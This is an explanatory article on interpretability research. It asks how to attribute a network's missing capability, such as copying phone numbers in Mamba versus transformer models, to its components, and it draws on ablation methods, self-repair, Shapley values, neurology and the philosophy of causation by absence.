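# Explaining a Missing Capability in a Neural Network by Its Other Components

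## The question and the parts of a network it concerns

Two neural networks of similar size and training can have different capabilities. Researchers who study the insides of such networks try to explain the difference by the networks' components. The weaker network may lack the component that performs the task, which is the usual first guess. It may instead have that component but fail at the task because of other components, which may fail to supply usable input, leave its output unused, or cancel it.

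*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can look up a number in a phone book. The prompt contains a made-up list of entries such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", then two worked examples, then a question about one of the names. The answer is in the prompt, so the model only has to copy it. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) reports the same test on models with 8 billion parameters. The transformer, the standard design for language models, answered almost perfectly for phone books of up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), the length of text used in its training. Two models of the Mamba family began to fail at around 500 tokens. Mamba is a state-space model (SSM), a design that stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of attending to all of them. The Mamba models have no attention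 heads, so an investigator who looks in them for an attention head that copies will not find one.

That may be part of the explanation, but the wrong answers tended to share several digits with the right number, in the right places, so the state had kept some information about each entry. The same models also did better when the prompt named the person before the phone book instead of after it, although their performance still dropped well before 4,096 tokens. Neither result fits a model that simply has no means of copying, and both suggest that part of the problem is what the state keeps. In a comparison like this one, the model that fails is called the target model and the model that succeeds is called the reference model.

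### The parts of a language model

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs according to rules learned from a corpus. Each token has a learned vector, its embedding. In a transformer, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text to which every later part adds its output. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions, which makes it practical to remove one and see what changes.

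Attention heads carry information between positions. A head computes a query vector $q_i$ at position $i$, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ at every position $j$ up to that point. It then adds to the stream

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j),$$

where the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. When $a_{ij}$ is large, position $i$ "attends to" position $j$. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. After the last layer, the output layer compares the final vector $h$ with a learned vector $w_v$ for each vocabulary entry $v$, and the product $w_v \cdot h$ is that token's score, or logit. A decoding rule picks the next token from the scores. Greedy decoding, the simplest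 rule, takes the highest.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a single attention head, an MLP layer, a direction in the residual stream, or a whole vision encoder attached to a language model.

An investigator studying attention heads can easily overlook the tokenizer and the decoding rule, which sit at the edges of the network. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) points out that developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on less data, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "fortawesome", a single token. A model asked about it described a game about building forts, but correctly described an icon library when the name was written "fort awesome", with a space. Their repair splits such tokens into more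 familiar pieces without changing the model. Across ten models, it fixed 85% of the tokens that had failed a test of repeating, spelling or measuring them. A copying test that used such tokens could make a working copying mechanism look absent.

At the other end, many systems apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) works out when this overturns a correct choice. If the right token has a positive score $z$ and leads an unpenalised runner-up by a gap $g$, dividing $z$ by the penalty $\theta$ hands the choice to the runner-up exactly when

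$$g < z\,(1 - 1/\theta).$$

With $z = 10$ and $\theta = 1.3$, any lead under about 2.3 is lost. On one code model, the formula predicted these flips almost without error over about 49,000 positions. Copying is especially vulnerable because the token to be copied has already appeared in the text, while a wrong rival may be new and escape the penalty. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) describes a stricter rule, n-gram blocking, which forbids exact repeats of earlier token sequences. That rule would prevent the model from repeating a phone number of any length, whatever the network had computed.

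Even without a penalty, the right token can lose narrowly. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, found that when models drift in the middle of a copied passage, the correct token typically scores just below its strongest rival. Their plugin nudges these near misses during decoding, and it raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% (relative) with the models' weights frozen. The plugin has small trained parts that read the model's hidden state, so this result doesn't show that decoding was the only problem, but it does mean that the frozen models were often close to copying correctly.

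### Induction heads

The best-known copying part in transformers is the induction head. Suppose the tokens so far are

Powell 609 Quinn 415 Powell

and the next token should be 609. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce it. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies into each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "609" now carries the information that "Powell" came just before. At the second "Powell", the query of the later head matches that record. This later head is the induction head. It attends to "609" and its output raises the logit of "609". The pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it works whatever A and B are. Because it takes two heads in sequence, the same group had earlier found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers and none in models with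 one.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Researchers score heads on these two properties and often set a threshold. So "there is no copying head" usually means that no head scored above the threshold on one kind of input.

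An attention head can matter for copying without having a high induction score. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) examines how small models copy numbers out of their own written-out arithmetic. In a Qwen model, only two of the twenty heads with the highest induction scores were also among the twenty that ranked highest in the paper's causal tests, about as many as expected by chance. In a Gemma model, seven heads were in both groups, including the one with the highest induction score.

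### Behaviour and capability

Behaviour is what a model outputs on a given occasion. A capability is reliable success on a defined task under stated conditions of prompting and scoring. The conditions are part of the definition because success can depend on them. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models copied sequences of items perfectly up to some length but failed on longer ones, so whether a model can copy depends on the length specified.

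A failed test shows bad behaviour under one set of conditions. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this distinction with a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured the effect in language models on tasks from analogical reasoning to judging grammar. Evaluation methods with extra demands gave lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. This complicates comparisons between models, since a demanding test hides more of the weaker model's ability.

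In the Mamba study, the transformer scored 46% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, and Mamba scored 28%, barely above guessing. The researchers then dropped the lettered options and checked which answer text each model assigned the highest probability. Both models scored 39%, a gain of eleven points for Mamba and a loss of seven for the transformer. The researchers concluded that the Mamba models have the same knowledge and need more training to learn the format. A related model, Mamba-2, did nearly catch up on the ordinary version after about three times as much training data, but it still failed the phone-book task. The format can therefore account for most of a poor score on one test but not on another, even within the same family of models.

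A capability is latent when most of the machinery for it is in place but the network's ordinary output does not show it. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) took models that were answering questions from memory and made them copy from the prompt instead by adding a vector to their activations. They describe this change as a "reactivation" and found it easier than switching models from copying to memory. A test that counted copied answers before the intervention would have missed the models' ability to copy.

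### Five places where the fault may lie

1. The part itself is missing. An attention-only transformer with one layer has no induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence.
2. An upstream part does not supply its input. The later head is ready to match, but no previous-token head has recorded which token came before which.
3. A downstream part does not read its output. The Mamba study hypothesises that its models know the answer text and cannot route that knowledge into the single letter that the exam scores.
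4. Another part suppresses the result. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), heads that copy a repeated name push the output towards that name when the task calls for the other one.
5. Training conditions kept the part from forming. At the size of GPT-2-small, most training runs that differ only in their random seed often fail to learn to continue a numbered list, according to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026).

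More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. For example, a previous-token head that never formed is a missing part if the question is about that head, but an upstream fault if the question is about the induction head that depends on it. In both cases, it is also a result of training. Philosophers have studied how to divide responsibility among several causes and how an absence can be a cause.

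### The methods and what they cannot reach

Ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, its average or its value on another input, to measure what changes. The removal effect is the performance a reference model loses when a component is ablated. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text for prediction. Small removal effects are harder to interpret because other components sometimes make up for the loss, which is called self-repair.

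A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information from a model's activations, for instance the first digit of Powell's number from the state of a Mamba model. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in readable form, but the model may not use it.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. *Copying Before Suppression* applies a closely related method to its copying heads, keeping the tokens the same and changing only the value vector at the first mention of the name. The study defines a copying head as one that carries the name itself, so its output would follow the substituted name. If a head only tracked which name repeats, its output would not change.

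A transplant copies activations or weights from a reference model into the target model. The performance that the target gains is the insertion effect.

All this runs into one difficulty. Nobody can ablate, in the target model, a part that the target model does not have. The investigator has to remove the part from a second model or put one into the target, and both routes give indirect evidence. A removal effect shows that the reference model depends on the part, which may count for little in a target with a different design. The limits of insertion are easiest to see in the terms of Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, who compares the expected error $E$ before and after an intervention $I_j$ at stage $j$ of the pipeline:

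$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[E] - \mathbb{E}[E^{I_j}].$$

A positive $\Delta_j$ shows that the intervention helps. It does not show that stage $j$ was the only root cause, because the stages interact.

Adding a part to a network can mislead researchers about what the network lacked. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained transformers with an extra output part that can point at an earlier position and copy the token there. These models reproduced random sequences much better than ordinary ones, even though the ordinary models already had parts that copy. On the shortest sequences, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while the models with the extra part had 4. The trouble seems to lie in the output layer, which is far narrower than the vocabulary and, in their measurements, discarded over 99% of the training signal (by gradient norm) on the way back to the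 rest of the network. On the trivial task of repeating a single symbol, ordinary models reached 34% accuracy with a vocabulary of 512,000 tokens, while models with the extra part solved it at every vocabulary size. When Godey and Artzi kept the extra part but stopped its training signal from reaching the other layers, most of the benefit disappeared. The extra part had therefore helped largely by changing how the other layers learned, at least in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

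### The same question in neurology

Neurologists faced this question first. Damage to one region of the brain can impair a function that belongs to another, and *Voxelwise structural disconnection mapping* (Wawrzyniak, Stockert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways this happens. In diaschisis, a term that Constantin von Monakow developed in the years before 1914, an intact region fails because it no longer receives input from the damaged one. In disconnection, two intact regions fail at a joint task because an injury has cut the fibres between them. The site of the injury is then a poor guide to the site of the function. For example, a lesion anywhere along the tract from the cortex to the spinal cord can weaken one side of the body. The classic disconnection case is the patient who can write but cannot read. Joseph Jules Dejerine argued in 1892 that such patients keep the region that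 stores the visual forms of words, but that what they see no longer reaches it. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* reports a later revision, in which the damaged tissue processes strings of letters as well as passing signals along, so the deficit comes partly from a missing component. Lesions are also limited as evidence. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) explains that if damage to X impairs Y, damage to X is sufficient for the deficit, but other damage may produce it too, as when patients lose their memory after lesions outside the hippocampus. Neurologists do have the advantage that their patient could usually read before the stroke. A target model has in most cases never had the capability, so a second model has to serve as the healthy comparison.

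## How an absence can be a cause, and how blame is divided

The Mamba models that failed the phone-book test lack attention heads. They also lack a search tool, a state ten times as large, and an extra output part that copies tokens from the prompt. Any of these would probably have helped, so the failure depends on the absence of each, but an investigator would normally mention only the missing attention heads. Once one absence counts as a cause, it is hard to exclude many others, which philosophers call the problem of profligacy.

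### Why people blame one absence and not another

The philosopher Beebee (2004) discusses the case of Flora, who usually waters her neighbour's orchids. When she stops, the orchids die. Most people would say that her failure to water them caused their death. Under a simple definition, an absence causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened had the absent event taken place. Flora's failure is a cause under this definition, but so is the failure of every other neighbour, and of strangers abroad who have never heard of the orchids, since the plants would have lived if any of these people had watered them.

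People may single out Flora because her failure is abnormal, but abnormality does not explain every case. If a dog goes blind because its owner ignored an eye infection, people blame the owner even if he always neglects his animals, because he had a duty to act. Beebee therefore considers a definition with a second condition, that the absence must be abnormal or violate a moral, legal or other norm. This definition matches ordinary judgements well, but she rejects it as an account of causation. People differ about how much foresight to demand of a drug company, and so about whether it should have foreseen a side effect, but the cause of the patient's illness should not vary with their standards.

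Beebee also tries a version without norms, in which the absent event must happen in some possible world "reasonably close" to ours. Flora was inclined to water the orchids, so a world where she does is closer than one where a stranger does. Beebee objects that any cut-off for closeness would be arbitrary, and she concludes that no objective feature separates the absences people call causes from the rest. In her view, causes are events and absences are not, so absences cause nothing, though they can still explain. "The orchids died because Flora didn't water them" is true because they would have lived if she had. "The orchids died because you didn't water them" is just as true, but it rarely answers what the questioner wanted to know.

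The same habit of judgement probably affects how people talk about language models. Because transformers are the standard design, a model without attention heads seems to lack something it ought to have, while a model without a search tool does not. If state-space models had become the standard first, people might usually have blamed the same model's failure on its state being too small.

*Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* (2025) defends a criterion that does not rely on norms. Some babies have a hole in the wall between the left and right sides of the heart, which lets blood low in oxygen flow across. Surgeons can close it with a patch of Gore-Tex. Before the operation, heart tissue and Gore-Tex are both missing from the hole, and either would stop the leak. The paper argues that only the missing heart tissue is a cause, because a hole is an absence of whatever its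 surroundings consist of. If someone has removed something from a surface, the absence that counts is that of the thing removed. Applied to networks, this criterion would count the absence of an ablated head as a cause, and perhaps also the absence of an induction head that never formed in a transformer. It would not count the absence of an attention head in a Mamba model, because the model consists of other parts. That seems too strict for comparing designs, because it would rule out one of the main explanations before any experiment. The paper covers only holes and surfaces, and leaves other absences for later work.

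### The contrast in the question

Botterill and Lavelle, in *The Absent Relata Problem*, start from the question being asked instead of the absence. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some particular alternative. The answer has to cite a difference between the history of what happened and the history the alternative would have had. Suppose a house uses too much electricity because the owner left an appliance on. Strangers also failed to switch it off, but nobody has in mind an alternative in which strangers do so. Only the owner's omission distinguishes what happened from what the questioner expected.

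When researchers compare models, the choice of reference model determines which absences can count as the cause. Suppose a Mamba model fails on a phone book of 1,000 tokens. If the question is why it fails where a transformer succeeds, its lack of attention heads is a candidate, since the transformer has them. If the question is why it fails at 1,000 tokens but succeeds at 300, that lack cannot explain the difference, because the model had no attention heads in either case. The cause must then be something that changed with the length, such as how much the fixed-size state had to hold. Two investigators with different reference models can therefore give different answers and both be right.

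Contrasting a transformer with a Mamba model leaves many possible explanations, because the two differ in many ways. A reference model that closely resembles the target is more informative. Botterill and Lavelle also say that a claim that an absence caused an outcome would be refuted by evidence that the outcome would have been the same with the missing thing present. Suppose a pedestrian slips on an icy pavement that nobody had gritted. If someone jostled her so hard that she would have fallen even on grit, the lack of grit is not why she fell. For a network, the test is to put the missing part into the target model and check whether it now succeeds.

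Even a successful repair doesn't fully explain a failure. In February 1941, doctors in Oxford gave penicillin to Albert Alexander, a police constable with a severe infection. He improved, the supply ran out, and he died in March. He died for lack of penicillin, but the multiplying bacteria killed him, and anything else that stopped them might have saved him. Botterill and Lavelle use the case against the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who locates the causal connection in what would have happened, namely a second dose leading to recovery. They reply that a doctor who wanted to interfere with the process would have had to act on the bacteria. On their account, "the absence of penicillin caused his death" is shorthand for saying that a whole situation, including a raging infection, produced his death, and that the death depended on there being no penicillin.

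A wrong phone number likewise comes from parts that the target model does have. Naming only a missing head does not explain why the Mamba models got several digits right and the rest wrong. Beebee would say that the head's absence explains the failure without causing it, while Botterill and Lavelle are willing to call it a cause. The disagreement matters little to an experimenter, because both views require knowing what the model would have done with the head in place.

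### Removal, insertion and interaction

Let $v(S)$ be a network's accuracy, in percent, when the components in the set $S$ work and the other components under study do not. The rest of the network stays the same. For two components X and Y there are four values: $v(\text{none})$, $v(X)$, $v(Y)$ and $v(XY)$. The removal effect, the insertion effect and a third quantity, the interaction, follow from them:

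$$\text{removal effect of } X = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all without } X)$$

$$\text{insertion effect of } X = v(\text{target with } X) - v(\text{target})$$

$$\text{interaction} = v(XY) - v(X) - v(Y) + v(\text{none})$$

The interaction is what the two parts achieve together beyond the sum of what each adds alone.

In two invented cases, the reference model has two parts and the target has neither. In the first, the task requires both parts, as copying requires a previous-token head and an induction head. In the second, either part is nearly enough on its own, as when two heads can each copy the number.

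| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\text{none})$ | 10 | 10 |
| $v(X)$ and $v(Y)$, each | 15 | 85 |
| $v(XY)$ | 90 | 90 |
| Removal effect of X | 90 − 15 = 75 | 90 − 85 = 5 |
| Insertion effect of X | 15 − 10 = 5 | 85 − 10 = 75 |
| Interaction | 90 − 15 − 15 + 10 = +70 | 90 − 85 − 85 + 10 = −70 |

When the task needs both parts, an investigator who only ablates will find X very important, and one who only transplants will find it almost useless. When either part is enough, the two investigators swap conclusions. Nobody has measured anything wrongly. The gap between their results is exactly the interaction:

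$$[v(XY) - v(Y)] - [v(X) - v(\text{none})] = v(XY) - v(X) - v(Y) + v(\text{none}).$$

The removal and insertion effects are therefore equal only when the interaction is zero. A positive interaction means the parts depend on each other, and a negative one means they can replace each other.

The insertion effect also depends on what the target already has. If the task needs both parts and the target lacks only X, inserting X raises accuracy from 15 to 90, a gain of 75 instead of 5. A small gain from inserting X therefore doesn't show that X is unimportant, since the target may lack Y too. If the target has X but lacks Y, it still scores only 15. An investigator who had seen X's large removal effect in the reference model might then suspect X, although X is present and would work if Y were added.

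### Equal shares of the credit

Game theory has a standard way to divide a team's winnings among its members, the Shapley value. Applied to a network, it works by adding the components one at a time, in some order, and recording how much each raises $v$ when it joins. A component's share is its average contribution over all possible orders. With $n$ components,

$$\phi_X = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(S_R \cup \{X\}) - v(S_R) \right],$$

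where $R$ runs over the $n!$ orders and $S_R$ is the set of components that come before X in the order $R$.

Two components can join in only two orders. If X joins first, it contributes $v(X) - v(\text{none})$, and if it joins second, it contributes $v(XY) - v(Y)$. X's share is the average of the two. When the task needs both parts, the contributions are 5 and 75, so the share is 40. When either part is enough, they are 75 and 5, and the share is again 40. The shares match because they always add up to $v(XY) - v(\text{none})$, which is 80 in both cases, and two interchangeable parts must split it equally. Two parts that don't interact, where each alone gives 50, would also get 40 each. An investigator therefore can't use the share to predict whether adding X will repair a target with neither part, because that depends on whether X contributes 5 or 75 when it joins first.

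Some neurologists use Shapley values because the effect of one lesion can depend on another. In the Sprague effect, damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, and further damage to the opposite superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, can partly restore it. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, argue that a strictly correct inference would need a score for every combination of intact and damaged regions. They divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which makes $2^8 = 256$ combinations. They had data from 148 stroke patients, with 77 cases for the left half and 72 for the right. They counted one patient, who had no damage in these regions, in both. After they classed every region as damaged or intact, the data covered only 37 of the 256 combinations for the left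 half and 40 for the right.

A machine-learning model predicted the missing scores. On a scale that ran from 0 to 21 in this sample, its predictions fell within three points of a patient's real score in just over half of cases, compared with about a third by chance. The shares depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. With one type of predictor, training on the percentage of each region destroyed and training on damaged-or-intact labels gave almost unrelated rankings of the regions (rank correlations of −0.21 for the left half and −0.05 for the right). With a different type of predictor, the rankings agreed better (0.81 and 0.46). Two regions received negative shares, which would mean that damage to them improves performance. Because so many scores were predicted, it is hard to know whether these regions suppress anything.

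Researchers who study neural networks can ablate any combination of components, so they do not have to wait for a patient with the right lesion. However, there are too many combinations to test them all, since 100 attention heads have about $10^{30}$. Sampling helps. Zavaglia and colleagues found that 100 random orders gave almost the same shares as the full calculation. But estimated shares, like exact ones, do not show the interaction between components.

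### Redundant causes

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough to produce it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. The bottle would have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw by itself.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who ablate one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. Suppose two neurons both excite a third, whose response levels off near its maximum. Either neuron alone can bring the third close to that maximum, so the other adds little. Ablating only one changes almost nothing, and a researcher who tests each in turn may dismiss both. The two neurons need not do the same job. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and one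 that detects political terms, both exciting a neuron that predicts the names of countries. Their effects could look the same on a narrow set of questions, and a researcher would need more varied questions to tell them apart.

In a related pattern called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Researchers have found a similar pattern in language models, where a backup head contributes little until someone ablates the main head, and then takes over some of its work. This is a form of self-repair. Mueller expects single ablations to reveal the main head and miss the backup. That is right if the backup recovers only part of the loss, but if it recovered all of it, single ablations would miss the main head too. A researcher cannot tell preemption from overdetermination by accuracy scores alone, because all four values of $v$ can be identical in both patterns. The researcher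 also has to check whether the second part is active while the first is working.

Mueller advises ablating components when they are active, injecting activity into them when they are not, and counting a component as a cause if it passes either test. In the either-enough case, the effect of removing X is only 5, which might fall below a researcher's threshold, but the effect of adding X to a network with neither part is 75, which would not. Ablating X and Y together would also reveal their effect, since accuracy would fall from 90 to 10. Testing every set of components is impossible in a large network, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. The problem may be milder in practice than in the example with the rocks. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of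 components that push in the same direction usually add up, so each component's effect can be measured.

### Chains of dependence

A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Her survival depends on her ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder. Yet her survival does not depend on the boulder, because she would also have lived if it had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not always transitive. Each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first.

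Mueller argues that this will be common in neural networks. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has given conditions that guarantee dependence along a whole chain from A through B to C. A must be able to bring about every value of B, and every path from A to C must pass through B. A single neuron or attention head will rarely meet these conditions, because many other components also act on it and information can bypass it. The entire residual stream at the end of a layer is more likely to meet them, but it is too large a unit to explain much.

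An investigator who blames an upstream part has to test whether repairing it corrects the final answer. Suppose that a target model's induction head depends on a previous-token head, and that the right answer depends on the induction head. Repairing the previous-token head may still not produce the right answer, because the repair may also change something that cancels the gain.

Looking only at the final answer leads to a different mistake. An earlier study had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after a list with items numbered 1, 2 and 3. One of the features it found, a pattern of activity in layer 3, promotes the next item in a sequence. The study's diagram showed nothing feeding into this feature, because the method measured effects on the model's output, not effects of one feature on another. Mueller reran the method to explain the layer-3 feature's activity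 instead, and found earlier steps. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the next detected runs of numbers in any order, and those in the layer after that detected increasing runs. With only the original diagram, a researcher who found no such layer-3 feature in another model would not have known which earlier parts to check.

### What a causal claim commits a researcher to

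"The target fails because it lacks X" can mean several of the things described above. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say researchers should say which one they mean. They want each claim to come with an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question; an intervention class, the set of manipulations the claim is about; and an equivalence class, the set of explanations the evidence cannot tell apart.

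Suppose a researcher has measured only $v(XY) = 90$ and $v(Y) = 15$ in the reference model, as in the both-needed case. The removal effect of X is 75. If the claim is that adding X would repair a target with neither part, however, the estimand is an insertion effect, which depends on the unmeasured $v(X)$. That value could be 15, meaning X needs Y, or 90, meaning X is enough on its own. Both explanations fit the evidence and so belong to the same equivalence class. With $v(\text{none}) = 10$, the first predicts a gain of 5 points from adding X, and the second predicts a gain of 80.

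Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels defined by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest covers associations, such as a probe that reads a digit from a model's activations. The next covers the effects of interventions, usually averaged over many prompts, and includes $v$. The highest covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as the claim that this model would have given Powell's number correctly if it had had the head. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Even if adding the head raises average accuracy to 85%, the question about Powell may be among the 15% that still fail. For the same reason, they argue, an activation patch that shifts the average output shows that the patched part is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that the part is necessary for the behaviour or is the only part that could change it.

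Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The count depends on how readers would normally interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use only out of habit. Joshi and colleagues rightly present the count as better evidence of loose wording than of false results.

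The 2026 paper takes a more pessimistic view of counterfactuals than Mueller, one of its authors, did two years earlier. He wrote then that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a neural network because researchers control the whole computation. That seems right for one prompt and one precisely described ablation, since a researcher can run the model again. But researchers still have to decide which ablation counts as "the model without this part". The answer can depend on whether they set a head to zero or to its average, and on whether they let the later layers respond or hold them fixed. The 2026 paper asks researchers to make such choices explicit.

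Comparing two models also requires assuming that a causal relationship found in one setting holds in another, which Joshi and colleagues discuss as transportability. The arithmetic above used a single function $v$ for both the reference model and the target, as if the target were the reference model with parts removed. Two separately trained networks are seldom related in this way. The target's later layers may never have learned to use the output of X, in which case a transplanted X would do nothing, even though a similar part that developed in the target during training might have worked. The assumption is guaranteed to hold only when the target is an ablated copy of the reference model.

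## Removing components from a model that has the capability

Many claims about missing components are based on ablating a copy of the reference model, which is easy to do. Suppose a transformer passes the phone-book test and a target model fails it. The investigator picks a component X in the transformer, perhaps because it has a high induction score, then ablates X and repeats the test. Accuracy falls, so X seems necessary for the task. The target has no X, and the investigator concludes that this is why it fails.

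The last step assumes that a model with X removed behaves like a model that never had it. The ablated transformer was trained with X working, so its later layers adjusted to X's output, and its other components had little pressure to learn the same job. The target was trained without X, and its other components may have learned to do some of X's job. Ablation can therefore overestimate how much lacking X impairs a model. It can also underestimate this if the transformer contains a backup that formed alongside X and the target has neither X nor the backup.

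Removing a part from a finished model can give a very different result from training a model without it. In Godey and Artzi's models, on the shortest sequences, removing the extra copying part after training would leave less than a third as many induction heads as formed in the models trained without it. Training without the part from the start avoids this problem, but it takes far more compute than an ablation.

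### What to put in the component's place

Later layers still need a vector in place of the ablated component's output, so the researcher has to choose one. The researcher has to make the same choice when ablating a direction that a probe has identified.

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. A head may add a large, nearly constant vector on every input. Zero ablation removes that constant along with the information about the prompt, so later layers receive a sum unlike any they received in training.

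Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of inputs. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this keeps activations closer to their usual range and deletes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Suppose a head signals that the answer is a telephone number. Its output is much the same on every phone-book prompt, so averaging over those prompts leaves the signal in place, while averaging over ordinary web text mostly removes it. The average may also be a vector that no input produces. For example, if a head writes two opposite vectors about equally often, its average is close to zero.

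Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. The component does produce this vector, but combining it with activations from a different prompt may create a state that never occurs naturally. The replacement can also carry wrong information. If a copying head's output is replaced with its output on another phone book, it may promote the wrong person's number, and accuracy then falls further than if the head had contributed nothing.

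*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another option, which is to use the constant that keeps the model's loss as low as possible. Any remaining loss then cannot come from a poor choice of constant. None of these methods is the least damaging in every network. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation, perhaps because units in these networks often output zero anyway. It therefore makes sense to repeat an experiment with a different replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did with zero and mean ablation.

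No replacement for a component's output reproduces a model that never had the component. A zero-ablated model resembles one in only one respect, because both lack the constant part of that output. But in a model that never had the component, the later layers would have adjusted to the lack.

### Direct and total effects

Ablating a component that does a lot of work sometimes changes the output very little. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this by comparing two quantities. The residual stream is a sum, so a head's output $c$ makes its own contribution to the score of the right token:

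$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{w_v \cdot c}{S}.$$

Here $w_v$ is the token's vector in the output layer, and $S$ is the scale by which the network divides the final vector before it reaches that layer. This contribution is the head's direct effect. The total effect is the change in the token's score when the researcher ablates the head and lets all later components respond. It includes whatever the head does by way of those components, so one might expect it to be larger than the direct effect. Often it is smaller, and the difference is self-repair:

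$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. Resample ablation usually reduces this direct effect to about zero, so $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = -0.5$. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, which means changes elsewhere in the network made up for 0.3 of the 0.5 removed.

Rushing and Nanda ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and, for the same head, varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

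Some of this is a by-product of the scaling. Ablating a head tends to shrink the final vector, so the network divides by a smaller number $S'$ and all the scores grow. If nothing else responds, the change in the right token's score is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the score was 10 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the score by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$. Rescaling has offset 0.19 of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has taken over any of the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider this figure rough.

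The type of ablation affects how much rescaling occurs. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the scale shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For a head in the last attention layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been promoting that token. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scale fixed.

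They also mention anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to show self-repair. If that holds up, ablation understates the importance of these heads less than it does for many others, which would help studies of copying.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave self-repair its best-known name in *The Hydra Effect*, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Researchers studying GPT-2 Small had earlier reported "backup heads" and suggested that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it.

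They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, after they ablated an attention layer such as layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the model's preferred answer. The late MLP layers, which lowered the score of that answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

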